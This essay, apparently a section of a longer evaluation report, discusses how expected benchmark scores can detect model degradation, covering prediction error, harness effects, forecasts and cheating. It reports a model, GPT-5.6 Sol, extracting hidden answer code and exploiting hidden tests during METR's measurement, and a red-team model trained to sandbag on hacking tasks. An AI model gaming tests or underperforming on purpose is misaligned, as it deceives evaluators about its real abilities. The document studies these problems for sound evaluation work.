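Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only older models' scores and one, five or ten of its own, chosen at random, to predict the rest of its scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. With five known scores, the median error ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano to 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

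These figures somewhat understate the prediction error, because the researchers again counted known scores as having zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest error among the eleven scores that were actually predicted. The middle model in the group had 34 scores. If its errors followed a normal curve, a reported error of 4.83 points would correspond to a median of about 5.7 points for the predicted scores alone, and 2.57 to about 4.3. With a median error of 5.7 points, an evaluator could reliably detect only losses of about 21 points or more, however long the test.

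The researchers also looked for what makes a prediction unreliable. They found eight factors that mattered:

| | Predictions were more accurate when |
|---|---|
| The model | it was a reasoning model |
| | it scored highly in general |
| | it had many known scores |
| | another model's scores closely tracked its own (a correlation of at least 0.95) |
| | the reference models included recent ones |
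| The benchmark | many models had taken it |
| | models' scores on it were close together |
| | scores on another benchmark closely tracked it (a correlation of at least 0.85) |

A new model on a private test lacks several of these advantages. It has few known scores, and few other models have taken the test. Reference models from the same provider seemed to matter less. Removing them did not clearly change the error, though one of the two tests narrowly missed significance (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.01).

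New models' scores can be harder to predict even when a method appears to do well. If new models generally score higher than old ones, predicting that rise improves the method's result, even if it can't tell the new models apart. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) removes this effect by measuring predictions against the new models' own average. On the HELM Lite leaderboard, one method's adjusted R² was then 0.31 lower for new models than for a control group of random ones, and the gap was about as large for the other methods.

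Strong reference models seem especially valuable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method that makes predictions from pairwise judgments and a small set of reference models. Removing the stronger models worsened the predictions much more than removing the weaker ones.

On some tests, scores rise so fast that older models' results barely help predict a new model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a system has to work out the rules. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a comparable harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

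An evaluator could have predicted little from two scores published between those dates. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, gives 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the next model gained the same number of percentage points, it would score about 15%, but if it gained the same amount on the logit scale, which BenchPress uses, it would score 64%. The second figure turned out to be close, but two scores weren't enough to show which scale to trust. An evaluator who expected 15% would have mistaken a 30% score from a faulty Astra for a very good result.

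The obvious remedy is to add recent, strong models to the reference group. In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos expanded their table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, but the median error in their original test on hidden scores fell only slightly, from 4.63 to 4.43 points. If no comparably strong model exists, they consider observational scaling laws better suited. This method summarises each model with a few capability values from a fixed set of standard tests and extrapolates from weaker models to stronger ones. When nearly every reference model scores close to zero, neither method has much information to use, and the evaluator should choose an easier test.

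### One model, two harnesses

On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% for it on the same hidden games. In the Standard harness, which gave the lower score, every model has the same minimal interface and decides which notes to carry forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and compaction condenses long conversations. The size of the gap depended on the reasoning effort:

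| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

An evaluator who expected 99.9% and ran Astra in the Standard harness would see a score at least 37 points lower, even if the model were working properly. Subtracting a fixed allowance for the harness wouldn't correct this, because the gap more than doubles from maximum to low effort. Reasoning effort had a large effect on scores without the adapter but almost none with it, so an evaluator who used only the adapter could easily miss a fault in the effort setting.

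Mixing harnesses can also make progress look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI had already found that the harness had a large effect on Sol's score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The caching bug in Claude Code had caused a similar loss. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also show a large gain.

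The remedy is to take the expected and observed scores from the same harness, at the same effort setting. The choice of harness depends on what the expected score is meant to represent. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different providers on equal terms, and the adapter to find out how well a model performs with its provider's own features. It now publishes both scores with labels. A customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's settings needs to compare adapter scores, because a fault in compaction would not show up in a harness that doesn't use it.

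### Forecasts that are too low

When no comparable model has taken a test, an evaluator might use expert forecasts of the score. A fault in the system doesn't lower these forecasts, but experts can underestimate what a sound system would score.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed.

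Suppose an evaluator had used 14% as the expected score for a model as good as GPT-5.2. A fault that halved its score would still have left it at about 17%, three points above the expected score.

The institute cautions that GPT-5.2's result is for the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time to limit contamination, and models may do worse on later sets. The third-quarter set was also small, with 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so this result alone is only moderate evidence that the forecast was too low. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

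An evaluator can raise a forecast to account for the typical past underestimate, or replace it with a comparable model's score as soon as one is available. Forecasters also disagree widely. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030, nearly twice the experts' median. So a score above the median forecast is poor evidence that a system is working properly, though a score far below it would be a stronger warning.

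### Scores inflated by cheating

The observed score can also be wrong, for example when a model cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

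METR obtained three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result and lower than Claude Mythos's. An evaluator who expected Sol to match Mythos would see a shortfall under METR's usual rule, but Sol would be far ahead if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

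The choice of rule also matters on an ordinary test. Suppose the biology model answers the 200 private questions on a computer where it can find part of the answer key. It answers 116 questions correctly without help, copies 18 answers and gets 66 wrong. The expected score is 67%. If copying counts as failure, the model scores 58%, nine points short. If copying counts as success, it scores 67% and there is no shortfall. If the evaluator leaves out the copied questions, it scores 64%, three points short.

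Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the tasks out can remove the most informative ones, which is why METR's middle estimate has such a wide interval. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. Until then, the evaluator can report the score under each rule, and should apply the same rules to the reference models. None of these steps helps with undetected cheating.

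METR instead relied on Sol's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a reasonable way to judge whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, but it wouldn't detect degradation, because an evaluator who substitutes the expected result for a missing measurement has nothing to compare with that expectation.

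### Models unlike their peers

A developer might deliberately remove hazardous biology from a model's training data. The model could then have exactly the scores in the last column of the first table without having lost any ability it once had. The expected score would be wrong because the reference models learned biology along with everything else.

Expected scores could also fail for a model with a new architecture. For example, a model that compresses its input into a small, fixed-size memory might answer short questions as well as its peers but do worse on long documents. If all the reference models can access the full text, the new model's expected score on long documents will be too high.

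Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. They didn't test whether architecture or training recipe affects the error. But being unusual in one respect doesn't guarantee a bad prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 both lay near the coding end of BenchPress's second factor, yet with five known scores for each, the median error was 7.5 points for Sonnet and 3.3 for Opus.

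An evaluator can estimate the risk by leaving out whole groups of reference models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this with 34 models from ten laboratories. It fits the relationship between coding and science scores on models from nine laboratories, predicts the science scores of the tenth laboratory's models, and repeats this for each laboratory. When judging a model from an unfamiliar developer, an evaluator could use the error from such a test instead of the usual prediction error. If the median error rose from 4.6 to 8 points, for example, the nine-point shortfall in biology would be less than one standard error.

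This method covers only the kinds of difference found among existing laboratories. For a new architecture, the parent model or an earlier training checkpoint is a better comparison. The evaluator can also ask the developer what it left out of the training data, ideally before the test, so that the developer can't make up an answer to excuse a low score.

### What expected scores can still detect

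Despite these failures, an evaluator can use expected scores to detect a large loss confined to one kind of task if the reference group contains close peers and the harness stays the same.

BenchPress's median error is 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions it rates most reliable, and it stays small for larger groups, at 2.51 points for the most reliable two fifths and 3.10 for the most reliable three fifths. With an error of 3.10 points and a 200-question test, an evaluator could reliably detect a loss of about 14 points, compared with 19 for a typical prediction.

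Taylor and colleagues' red team trained one model, Oak, to sandbag only on hacking challenges, where it scored about 13 points below its ability. On a 200-question test, comparing a model's score with a typical prediction would detect a loss of that size about half the time. Using a prediction from the most reliable fifth would raise that to about nine times in ten. The blue team had no such prediction because the rules kept it from working out which public models it was testing.

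A vague expectation can be enough to justify an investigation when the shortfall is very large. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Nobody had calculated an expected score from these feats, but the poor result prompted engineers to read the model's attempts at the benchmark's games, where they saw it working out the rules again after every move. This led them to find that its earlier reasoning was being discarded, and changing two settings raised the score by 25 points.
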